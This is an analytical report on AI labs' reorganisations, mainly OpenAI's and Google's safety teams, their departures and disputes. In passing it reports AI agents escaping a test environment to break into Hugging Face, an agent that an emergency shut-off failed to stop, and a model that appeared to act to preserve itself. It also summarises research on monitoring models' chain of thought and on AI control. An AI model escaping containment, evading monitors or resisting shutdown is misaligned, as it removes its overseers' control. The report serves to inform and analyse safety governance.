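*Organization and environment* (Lawrence and Lorsch, 1967), a study of American companies in chemicals, food and packaging, gives a classic account of why structure matters. Its two central terms, as Buteau summarises them in *Lessons from Paul R. Lawrence and Jay W. Lorsch*, are differentiation and integration. Differentiation is the degree to which departments develop their own goals, structures and outlooks to suit the part of the world they deal with. Integration is the collaboration they need to produce something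 together. A research group may plan in years and a product group in weeks, and each may be right to do so, but the difference makes it harder for them to agree on what to build next.

Lawrence and Lorsch concluded that no structure is best everywhere, because the right balance depends on a company's surroundings. By that logic, Google had good reason to bring researchers and product teams closer together once AI models became something it could sell. The theory is less able to explain why a company would change its structure and then change it back while its surroundings stay the same.

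### Why alternating can beat staying put

According to MBA Depot's *The Fit and the Pendulum*, the management scholar Todd Zenger kept hearing about such companies from his business students, many of whom worked for large corporations. *Being Efficiently Fickle* (Nickerson and Zenger, 2002) argued that the switching could be efficient, even though it looked irrational.

Their argument starts from the premise that formal structures come in distinct types. A research team reports either to the head of research or to the head of a product, and there may be no workable arrangement in between. Some companies try giving everyone two bosses, but that structure is difficult to run. Yet the company may want something in between, with researchers who care about the product and also pursue questions with no immediate use.

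When a company moves its researchers into a product division, they still call their old colleagues and judge ideas by the old standards. For some months the company has the product division's priorities and the research department's habits, so it gets some of the benefits of both. The habits fade as people stop calling and new recruits arrive who never knew the old department. Before the researchers shift too far towards the product division's way of working, the company moves them back, and the process runs in reverse.

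Gulati and Puranam (2009) illustrate a similar effect in *Renewal Through Reorganization*, using a reorganisation at Cisco Systems. They argue that informal ties can, under some conditions, encourage valuable behaviour that the formal structure does not emphasise.

#### An illustrative example

The formula and numbers in this example are invented to show the mechanism. Let x measure how centralised a lab's habits are, from 0, where each team settles everything itself, to 1, where everyone waits for the centre. The lab works best when x is near 0.5, but its formal structure can only be centralised or decentralised. After it centralises, habits move towards 1:

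x(t) = 1 − (1 − x₀)e^(−kt)

Here x₀ is the starting point, t is the time in months and k is the speed at which habits change. Suppose k is 0.1 and the lab starts at 0.4. It reaches 0.6 when e^(−0.1t) has fallen to 2/3, so t = ln(1.5)/0.1, or about four months. The lab then decentralises. Habits drift towards 0, following x(t) = x₀e^(−kt), and take about another four months to return to 0.4.

While it alternates, the lab is never more than 0.1 from its ideal, and its average distance is about 0.05. If it had stayed centralised, x would have reached 0.82 after a year and kept rising towards 1, which is 0.5 from the ideal. Suppose that each full unit of distance costs $10 million a month. Alternating then saves about $4.5 million a month compared with settling at either extreme, or $18 million between reorganisations. Alternating is worthwhile if each reorganisation costs less than that in lost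 work and departures.

The time between reorganisations depends on how quickly habits change and how much drift the lab will tolerate.

| Speed of habits (k, per month) | Months between switches at 0.4 and 0.6 | Months between switches at 0.3 and 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.05 | 8.1 | 16.9 |
| 0.02 | 20.3 | 42.4 |

Because habits change slowly, the lab stays near its ideal for longer after each switch and needs to reorganise less often. If habits changed overnight, each switch would move the lab straight from one extreme to the other. This is why Nickerson and Zenger see benefits in inertia, which other theorists treat mainly as a danger to companies.

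#### Evidence from other industries

Raveendran's phone makers did tend to alternate. Companies with a larger share of functional units, such as a single research department serving every product, usually moved next towards units organised around a product or market, and vice versa. They also left functional structures sooner than product or market ones. Raveendran suggests that people with similar training learn to work together faster, so a functional structure solves the problem it was meant for and reveals its weaknesses sooner.

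Chance could explain part of this pattern. If companies chose structures at random, a moderate one would usually follow an extreme one, which would look like deliberate alternation. Raveendran could not rule out chance as an explanation for the direction of the changes, but it would not explain the difference in timing.

*Sailing into the wind* (Boumgarden, Nickerson and Zenger, 2012) compared well-known company cases and concluded that alternating between pursuing new ideas and refining old ones may bring better long-run results than doing both at the same time. A few famous cases are a weak test of the theory, which two of the three researchers had themselves proposed. *An empirical examination of vacillation theory* (Kang, Kang and Kim, 2017) ran a large statistical test, using patents to track how often companies shifted between seeking new knowledge and extending what they had. It found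 that shifting too often and shifting too rarely were both undesirable. Patents show what a company researches, not who reports to whom, so the result supports the general idea of alternating more than any particular rate of reorganisation.

### How well the theory fits the labs

Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind supports one premise, that habits change more slowly than structure. After 2023 the two groups had one name and one leader, but the researchers stayed on separate continents. Love, Ghaffary and colleagues report in *Google shifts AI leadership to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* that this complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides. Three years later, Google was still trying to bring Gemini's leaders together in California. By this account, the lag was a nuisance and did not produce a useful mixture of two cultures.

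In other cases, people's work changed before the formal structure did. Kavukcuoglu was running Gemini's development long before Google gave him the top job, and Brockman had been in charge of OpenAI's products for weeks before the company made the role permanent. In Nickerson and Zenger's theory, managers change the structure to change people's habits, but managers at Google and OpenAI sometimes changed it to match what people were already doing.

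Some labs seem to alternate between making changes and reversing them. Microsoft put Copilot and model building under Suleyman in 2024 and separated them in 2026, and OpenAI has twice created and closed a robotics team. Google, however, has been consolidating its model work for more than three years and has not reversed that.

Even Microsoft's reversal fits the worked example poorly. With k at 0.1, habits would go from 0.4 to 0.95 in two years, far past the point where the company should have switched. They would take two years to go from 0.4 to 0.6 only if k were about 0.017, and at that rate they would need more than three years to cover half the distance to their new state. That seems slow for a field in which people change jobs so often. The company may instead have waited two years because it tolerated more drift or found reorganising very disruptive.

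A larger difficulty is that the theory explains switching under stable conditions, and the labs' conditions have not been stable. Between 2024 and 2026, coding tools became a major business and the lead in model quality passed from one lab to another several times. Lawrence and Lorsch's simpler account, in which companies adapt to changes in their surroundings, explains most of what the labs did.

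### Imitation, politics and new leaders

Labs may also copy one another. Several brought model building into a single organisation within a few years of each other, but companies that face the same shock may also respond alike without copying. Phone makers' reorganisations, for example, clustered around the dot-com crash of 2001 and again in 2007, when Apple launched the iPhone and the mortgage crisis began. Better evidence of copying would be a lab that adopted a rival's structure without having the rival's problem, or a planning document that cited the rival as the model.

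The evidence for office politics is more direct, though it comes from anonymous sources. One person familiar with OpenAI's internal politics described executives competing for Altman's attention, and an Axios source credited Kavukcuoglu with navigating Google's internal politics well. If politics is the main cause, powerful executives should end up running teams whose work has little in common. Brockman's responsibilities, which range from data centres to ChatGPT to robot hardware, could be an example, but they could equally reflect a sincere plan to build one general product. The political explanation would look stronger if Brockman left and OpenAI divided those teams among the remaining executives without changing its strategy.

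New leaders sometimes reorganise to mark their arrival. New chief executives cannot explain the labs' reorganisations, because Pichai, Nadella and Zuckerberg held their posts throughout, as did Altman apart from a few days in 2023. In Raveendran's data, too, a change of chief executive did not reliably predict a reorganisation in the following year after controlling for other causes, although the sample contained few such changes. New division heads are a more likely cause. Microsoft created Microsoft AI when it hired Suleyman, and Meta created its Superintelligence Lab under Wang. In both cases the company chose the leader and created the unit in a single decision, so it makes little sense to ask which caused the other. A fairer test would compare how often leaders who inherit an existing unit, as Kavukcuoglu did, reorganise it in their first year and in later years.

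To test Nickerson and Zenger's explanation against all of these, a researcher would need to know how people's working habits changed after each reorganisation. Messages, shared code and jointly written papers could show who still worked with former colleagues and for how long. If the theory is right, managers should sometimes reverse a structure while the lab is doing well, because they can see the old habits fading. If reversals come only after a missed deadline or a rival's release, the DeepMind engineer's explanation is enough to account for them. Outsiders can compare the dates of reorganisations with release dates and benchmark scores, but only the labs have the messages and code.

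## What happened to OpenAI's safety teams?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on safety. It then changed the managers above its remaining safety staff, probably twice. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also dissolved a fourth team, Preparedness, which the company denies. Each of the four teams lost its leader, through a resignation or a new post, at about the time it was dissolved or reportedly dissolved. It is therefore hard to tell whether OpenAI decided to stop the work or the teams ended because the people who ran them left.

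| Team | Task | Lifespan | Leaders | Where staff or duties went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Finding ways to control AI much smarter than people | July 2023 to May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who resigned | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | Advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for very capable AI | Until October 2024 | Miles Brundage, who resigned | Other teams |
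| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's stated mission | About October 2024 to February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, who became chief futurist | Other teams |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Late 2023 to July 2026, or still in existence | Dylan Scandinaro, who took a narrower job | Senior researchers, one for each kind of risk |

### Superalignment

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023. Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, led it with Leike, its head of alignment. The team's job was to find ways to align models that know more than the people judging their answers. Labs usually align a model by having people judge its answers and rewarding the good ones, but this fails when the model knows so much more than the judges that they can't tell a good answer from one that only looks good.

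The company promised 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, to be used over four years. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* describes the pledge as 20% of the company's compute, which would be far more, because OpenAI has added a lot of computing capacity since 2023.

Fortune later reported that the team never got its 20%. How serious that was depends on when the compute was due. If OpenAI had planned to spread it evenly over 48 months, then over the roughly ten months the team lasted, it would have owed the team about a fifth of the total, or roughly 4% of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. Outsiders can't work out how far short OpenAI fell without a schedule and a record of what the team used. But Silicon UK's *Former OpenAI Executive Raises Safety Concerns* reports that Leike thought the company was putting too few resources into the problem. Once the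 team was gone, nobody had an obvious claim to the promised compute.

Sutskever and Leike both left in mid-May 2024. Leike wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders over the company's core priorities, and that the disagreement had reached a breaking point. He also wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*).

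Altman and Brockman wrote in a joint reply that OpenAI did not yet know when it would reach its safety bar for future releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines". Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) also reports that the team had disbanded, although OpenAI said the team's work would continue elsewhere in the company.

Reporting by Fortune (2024) supports Leike's complaint about processes. People familiar with the situation told the magazine that OpenAI gave staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before launching it that same month. The launch came before Altman and Brockman made their statement, so it doesn't show that they broke their word.

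Much of the team's knowledge probably left the company rather than moving to other teams. By late August, Fortune (2024) had listed eight more departed researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, and linked their exits to those of Sutskever and Leike.

Former staff had been able to say little about such things. Since at least 2019, OpenAI had required people who left to sign a lifetime agreement not to criticise the company or disclose the agreement itself. Those who refused stood to lose their vested equity, which was often most of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher, refused to sign and told a journalist about the terms, which became public the day after Leike's departure. OpenAI then dropped them. People who left quietly before May 2024 may therefore have had complaints but stayed silent to keep their equity.

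### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

The AGI Readiness team advised on policy and did not train models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people can. In October 2024 Brundage, also a senior policy adviser, announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would disband the team. Its economic researchers went to the company's chief economist, and the rest were "distributed among other teams".

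Brundage's reasons for leaving were milder than Leike's. Business Insider reports that Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish. The change still led at least one colleague to resign soon afterwards. That colleague had joined in 2021 and worked on tests for dangerous capabilities and on rules for AI agents. In a farewell message, the colleague praised OpenAI for supporting neglected research, but said the work would be easier to do outside the company now that Brundage and the team were gone.

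Mission Alignment started at about the time AGI Readiness ended. It had six or seven members and lasted 16 months. Its job was to help staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When OpenAI dissolved the team in February 2026, it called the change a routine reorganisation and gave Achiam the new title of chief futurist. Achiam resigned about five months later.

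Superalignment did technical research on controlling models, while Mission Alignment was a small group concerned with the company's purpose. It is therefore misleading to call Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, as TNW does and Gizmodo suggests. OpenAI's alignment research continued separately, and by 2026 it had its own head, Mia Glaese. Dissolving Mission Alignment removed a group that could remind colleagues of the company's purpose, but it did not end research on making models safe.

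### The safety reporting line in March and July 2026

Another group, Safety Systems, does most of the safety work needed to release a model, and it has outlasted all of these changes. Johannes Heidecke succeeded Lilian Weng as its head in 2024. His responsibilities included tests for dangerous capabilities and reward systems that grade a model's answers against written rules.

Until March 2026, according to The Information, Altman oversaw safety and security directly. That month safety went to Chen and security to Brockman.

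In July, Chen told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Glaese, the vice president of research, whose role expanded to include safety. Heidecke was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head of Safety Systems under Glaese. Chen gave coordination as the reason, writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them more often, so "we have bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before", according to PYMNTS. Chen also wanted safety staff to have an earlier say in decisions about models and launches.

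If The Information was right, safety and research had the same boss from March, though some reports said OpenAI merged safety into research in July. In July, OpenAI put Glaese between the head of Safety Systems and Chen. That would mean the head of Safety Systems was one step below the chief executive before March, two after March, and three after July.

Only one report describes the March change. If that report is wrong, the July change did end a separate reporting line. But TNW described the July change as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead, which is consistent with an earlier change, although TNW did not say when the first one happened. The clearest difference in July was that Safety Systems and alignment research came under the same vice president.

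It is also unclear whether Heidecke's departure led to the reorganisation or the reverse. PYMNTS puts the reorganisation first. TNW's opening sentence does too, but the introduction above the article puts Heidecke's exit first. The public statements are consistent with either a company reorganising for convenience when it has to replace a manager, or a manager resigning over the loss of direct access to senior executives.

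Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, left in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Bakalar was the company's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Counting Achiam and Heidecke, four senior people left in about six weeks.

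### The dispute over Preparedness

The Preparedness team, set up in late 2023, assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and designed ways to prevent them. OpenAI hired the team's last known leader, Dylan Scandinaro, from Anthropic in February 2026. OpenAI still had a head of preparedness when it reorganised safety in July, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*.

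In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that senior staff in existing teams had taken over parts of its work, such as biological risks and hacking. OpenAI denied this on August 18. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The spokesperson added that OpenAI had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) carries the same statement. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

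The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. Both say that a different senior person handles each kind of risk. OpenAI does not seem to have laid anyone off in the reorganisation. Scandinaro stayed and now works on the implications of AI that can improve itself, a narrower job than leading the whole team.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the Preparedness staff still form a team. A team normally has a head, members who work mainly for that head, and usually its own plans and budget. OpenAI's statement named the areas of risk and the executive above them, but not a head of Preparedness. This omission fits the Financial Times' account slightly better, but it is not decisive, because a spokesperson asked about a team may not think to name its head. An internal staff list from August would settle the matter.

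OpenAI's supposed explanation is also in doubt. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* reports that the company described the change as streamlining before its planned share listing. Ifeng, relaying the same Financial Times reporting, says OpenAI used that explanation for executives' departures instead. Ifeng's version makes more sense, since OpenAI denies disbanding the team and so is unlikely to have explained why it did.

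The answer matters most for risks that span more than one subject. For example, a model's hacking skill could help it get access to computers that it then uses to improve itself. One specialist might judge the hacking tolerable and another the self-improvement, without either considering the combination. TNW wrote before the denial that no single team now had an overview of all the risks. OpenAI says Jain does oversee all of them, but Jain also runs the rest of Safety Systems and may have less time for such questions than a full-time head of Preparedness would.

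### The Hugging Face incident and the August slowdown

OpenAI made its July changes in the same month it revealed the break-in at Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, it slowed development of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's hacking ability.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | OpenAI dissolves Mission Alignment and hires Scandinaro to lead Preparedness |
| March | Safety reportedly moves under Chen, and security under Brockman |
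| July | OpenAI reveals the Hugging Face break-in and puts its safety teams under Glaese; Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal leave |
| End of July | OpenAI disbands Preparedness, according to the Financial Times |
| Early August | OpenAI slows work on Astra |
| August 18 | OpenAI denies that it disbanded Preparedness |
| Late August | METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, publishes a report on the break-in |
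| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra |
| September 12 | Altman promises outside evaluators access like that of employees |
| Late September | OpenAI cancels the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 1 | The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI has dismissed three safety researchers |
| Early October | David Robinson's resignation essay appears |
| November 16 | OpenAI announces four outside assessors |

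The break-in happened before the change to Preparedness, so that change cannot have caused it. The July change of reporting line probably didn't cause it either, because according to TNW the agents had been active for months before anyone noticed. The March change could have overlapped with the incident, but nobody has produced evidence of a connection.

On September 29 the New York Times reported that OpenAI employees had warned executives about weaknesses in the company's security and model testing. Some of them had been worried before any agents escaped, according to Mint's *OpenAI fires 3 AI safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential company information*. If so, staff had noticed at least part of the danger, and the problem was instead getting someone to act on it. A reorganisation can make that easier or harder, depending on whom the worried staff report to afterwards.

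The August slowdown shows that OpenAI could still find a dangerous capability and respond to it. It is weaker evidence that the new arrangement works, because OpenAI had split up the risk work only days earlier and was probably still relying on tests and habits from before the change. OpenAI has not said who decided on the slowdown. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in late September is better evidence, because it shows that someone in the company could still stop a launch about two months after the change.

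### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. In early October Robinson resigned and explained why in an essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*.

Robinson mainly criticises what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, watches for problems and strengthens the safeguards as they appear. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports that Robinson calls this trial and error and wrote that the time for it was over. The method suits products whose failures are small and reversible. Robinson argues that losing control of a powerful AI system might be neither, so the company would have no chance to learn from the first serious mistake.

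The essay compares AI with nuclear power and aviation, which use several layers of protection so that one broken part or human error does not lead to disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes Robinson's view that OpenAI and other labs work with "far less redundancy and rigor", even though losing control of an AI would do more harm than any single meltdown. Robinson points to the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which an emergency shut-off failed to stop an agent.

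Robinson asks AI companies to make more use of other industries' safety expertise. Robinson also says that before companies build much more capable systems, researchers need to find ways to ensure that models will make safe choices when nobody is watching. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes Robinson's explanation that this has not happened because OpenAI's approach begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise".

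OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Examples that support this include the August slowdown and the cancelled launch. The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring during training.

These examples answer only part of the criticism. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, so a rule about when to release a model would not have prevented the break-in. OpenAI paused some of its training only afterwards, which is the pattern Robinson describes. Astra is a better example for the company, because OpenAI found the dangerous ability itself before customers had the model, and delayed the release.

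Robinson oversaw 12 of these reports and so was well placed to judge how much time staff had for safety before a launch. Robinson considered staying to press for a change of outlook, but decided that the company's pace made this almost impossible. If the problem is speed and overconfidence, moving safety teams to a different manager will not do much to fix it.

### The dismissal of three researchers

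Around October 1, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni studied monitorability, which is whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes out as it works. Both also took part in the Hugging Face investigation. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reports that METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days in OpenAI's offices for that investigation. Korbak was their main technical contact. Wang managed research programmes and helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured written arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

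OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there was a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), and it did not link the firings to contact with METR or to the Hugging Face incident. It has not published details of what any of them did.

The three researchers give different accounts of what the company told them:

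- Korbak was told in a meeting that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, as he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’*.
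- Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
- Wang says the company's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes, according to the letter that the three sent to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*.

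The letter also denies that any of them leaked the information behind a September article about Astra's monitorability. It argues that the rules for sharing information during the Hugging Face investigation were written as the work went on. If so, conduct that managers accepted in August could have looked like a violation by October.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reproduces the statement, in which OpenAI also said that the decisions had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that it forgives mistakes made in good faith. This conflicts with Korbak's account that a manager gave contact with METR as the reason. Both accounts could be accurate if the manager gave only part of the reason, or if the problem was a particular disclosure rather than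 the contact itself.

The researchers' record of criticism fits either explanation. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* collects public posts in which all three expressed alarm about AI. In one, Korbak was glad to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with much of what OpenAI did. The company had therefore tolerated open criticism for some time. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees also signed a petition for slower AI development, which would be nearly 9% of the company's staff in July. If OpenAI had wanted to punish such views, it could have targeted hundreds of people. But these three were unusually prominent, and Korbak and Balesni worked closely with outsiders, which could have made them more threatening to executives or more likely to break a rule about confidential information.

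Whatever the reason, the dismissals removed people whose work was hard to replace. A month earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and Korbak had been trying to find out why. The letter also says that remaining staff are now afraid to speak. OpenAI says spirited debate continues every day. There is no independent survey of its staff to test either claim.

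### The outside assessors

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that would make models harder to monitor, and to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside groups. OpenAI agreed that monitorability needs a commitment from the whole industry, including itself, and said it was completing contracts with assessors.

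On November 16 OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out procedures for talking with employees, settling disputes and publishing findings. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a pretext to drop METR, but it did not.

Their other fear, that auditors would get narrower access, looks better founded. Altman had promised employee-like access. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve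 OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It would therefore be hard for an employee to use this route to report a problem without a manager finding out. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

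## What happened to safety teams at Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic?

Google has moved its safety and responsibility teams several times, and in opposite directions. Microsoft and Meta each ended a well-known responsible-AI team in 2023 and left much of the work to other groups. There is no public record of Anthropic dissolving a safety team, but it regrouped three research teams in 2026, including the one that tests its models for dangerous abilities.

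### Google before 2026

| Date | Team | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Responsible AI teams | Separate groups | One group under Marian Croak |
| 2022 | Responsible Innovation | Its earlier place in the company | Office of Compliance and Integrity |
| Early 2024 | About 90% of Responsible Innovation | Office of Compliance and Integrity | Trust and Safety |
| April 2024 | Responsible AI teams | Google Research | Google DeepMind |
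| September 2026 | AI responsibility team of about 90 | Google DeepMind | Global affairs |

The 2021 reorganisation followed a public dispute over the departure of Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's research on AI ethics. She left in December 2020 after a disagreement over a paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn* (Grant and Bass, 2021) described the new structure under Croak as an attempt to stabilise the groups working on ethics research and products.

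Google set up a separate group, Responsible Innovation, in 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, a contract with the Pentagon. Its staff, eventually about 30 people, checked internal projects against the company's AI principles. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) reports that the company enlarged the team that year and then moved it into the compliance office to centralise governance.

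Google's responsible AI innovation team reviewed more than 500 projects in 2023, including the chatbot Bard, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. In early 2024 its founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, and Google moved 90% of the staff, or about 27 people, to Trust and Safety. Google said the work would continue but gave few details of how.

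These reviews were voluntary for most Google teams, though Gennai had encouraged teams to request them before a project's design was settled. Voluntary reviews happen only if project managers know whom to ask and think a review is worth the trouble, so the practice can easily lapse when the reviewers change departments and their leader leaves. Some form of review survived. Google's 2026 progress report describes central expert risk reviews for the many applications the company launches, but it gives no number to compare with the 500.

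Digital Watch also places Trust and Safety within the global affairs division, so Google had moved most of one responsibility team into that division more than two years before it moved the 90 people from DeepMind.

Meanwhile, Google was building up safety work inside DeepMind. TechCrunch reported in February 2024 that DeepMind had formed an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, which combined existing safety teams with new ones. Anca Dragan, a robotics researcher from Berkeley, led it.

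Pichai's April note, which moved the responsible AI teams out of Google Research, came shortly after Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people because it was producing historically inaccurate ones, according to Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams*. Pichai did not mention the episode, but promised standard launch requirements for AI features, more red teaming and a stronger "feedback loop between models, products, and users". On that reasoning, the two moves of early 2024 were compatible, because some staff went to where Google trains its models and others to where it checks its products.

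### The team that left DeepMind in 2026

Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal reported the September 2026 move, which affected both the staff who test for weapons risks and the researchers who study chatbots' effects on users. Woo had seen the internal email announcing it, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026).

Staff told their managers that they feared for their independence and their access to the Gemini teams' work. Testers in a lobbying division might come under pressure over what to publish, even with full access to the models. Separately, they might miss a danger because nobody told them about a new training method, which freedom to publish would not prevent. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) adds that some employees thought the team would be less able to spot cybersecurity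 threats in new models.

According to Blueprint for Free Speech, some members asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The number who asked is unknown. Their requests are better evidence of alarm than complaints on a message board, because these people were willing to give up their jobs on the team to avoid the move. The refusals are harder to interpret, since agreeing might have left the team without some of its best researchers when it arrived in global affairs.

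Helen King, DeepMind's vice president of responsibility, gave staff assurances about compute and headcount. *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned Daily News summary and a weak source, reports that the team would keep its access to DeepMind's compute. That would remove one practical obstacle, but it wouldn't help the testers learn what the Gemini developers were planning.

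Google publicly defended the change by saying it was "bringing our AI responsibility teams closer together". This is partly reasonable, since Trust and Safety already ran its own tests and evaluations, and most of the former Responsible Innovation staff had moved there. People who test a model for biological risk and people who look for abuse of the finished product can learn from each other. But Google did not explain in its statement why being close to the models, Pichai's reason for the 2024 move, mattered less in 2026, when the models were far more capable.

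The move was part of a wider integration of DeepMind with the rest of Google, and it came weeks after Kavukcuoglu took over from Hassabis. When Pichai and Hassabis announced the handover, they did not mention safety or responsibility among Kavukcuoglu's duties. Their message was short and about leadership, so the omission may mean nothing, but it is consistent with a plan to focus DeepMind on building models.

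Safety and policy already overlapped at DeepMind. Some safety staff reported to Tom Lue, who also ran legal and policy teams and whose title, according to Stanford University, was vice president of frontier AI global affairs. Now, however, every manager above the 90 was outside the lab.

That matters for launch decisions, because DeepMind's own Launch Review forum approves model releases. The lab also has a Responsibility and Safety Council, which evaluates its research, projects and collaborations. King co-chairs the council with Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*. If the moved team is still represented on both bodies, its findings can still reach the people who decide. Google has not said publicly whether it is.

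### The safety research that stayed

Daily News reports that the safety teams covering model behaviour, privacy and security stayed in DeepMind. The AGI Safety and Alignment Team, led by Rohin Shah, very probably stayed too, though none of the reports on the move mention it. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as the main group at DeepMind working directly on technical approaches to existential risk from AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future.

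Much of its recent research concerns the chain of thought, the text a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. Many researchers had concluded that this text was little use for monitoring, because it often misrepresents how the model got its answer. Shah's team argued that the misrepresentation happens mainly on easy tasks, which a model can do without writing anything down. On a hard task the model needs the text to reach the right answer, so the text should contain information a monitor can use. The team's experiments supported this, since models struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning. The argument would fail for a model that did its difficult reasoning internally, so the team also developed a way to measure how far the argument applies to a new model design.

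The team is preparing for that possibility with what it calls AI control, which means restricting and monitoring a model that may not act as its developers intend. It has worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring into the AI agents that staff use internally. It also investigates the causes of suspicious behaviour. When one model seemed to be trying to preserve itself, the researchers traced the behaviour to ambiguous instructions.

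Until recently the team avoided working on Gemini's day-to-day safety problems because they took a lot of effort and seemed to be poor guides to future risks. It changed its mind after deciding that current models probably resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research. A newer group within the team, called Deep Alignment, now works with Gemini's developers to get its methods into the released models. Another project, on probes (small detectors that read a model's internal activity for signs of misuse), needed similar collaboration because installing them in Gemini meant changing many parts of the infrastructure that runs it.

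While Google moved its responsibility team away from the Gemini developers, its alignment researchers had been moving towards them, without any change of reporting line. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) list the alignment researchers' reasons for working in a lab, which are access to frontier models, information about how Google produced them, and large amounts of compute. The responsibility team feared losing the second of these. The post is a recruitment advertisement, but a fairly candid one, in which Farquhar and Shah concede that the alignment team's focus on future systems probably made it late to useful work on present ones.

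The two groups also contribute to the same decisions. When DeepMind published the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework in 2024, the alignment team did much of the related work. By July 2026, Shah and Farquhar wrote, the work had spread to "a huge number of teams across Google". For the risk report on Gemini 3 Pro, the alignment team supplied tests of whether a model can act stealthily and recognise its own situation, while partner teams supplied tests of manipulation and hacking. This is the clearest case of safety work growing at Google, and the growth came mostly from adding teams. The company therefore had practice combining results from several divisions before it moved the 90, which makes the staff's fears somewhat less likely to come true.

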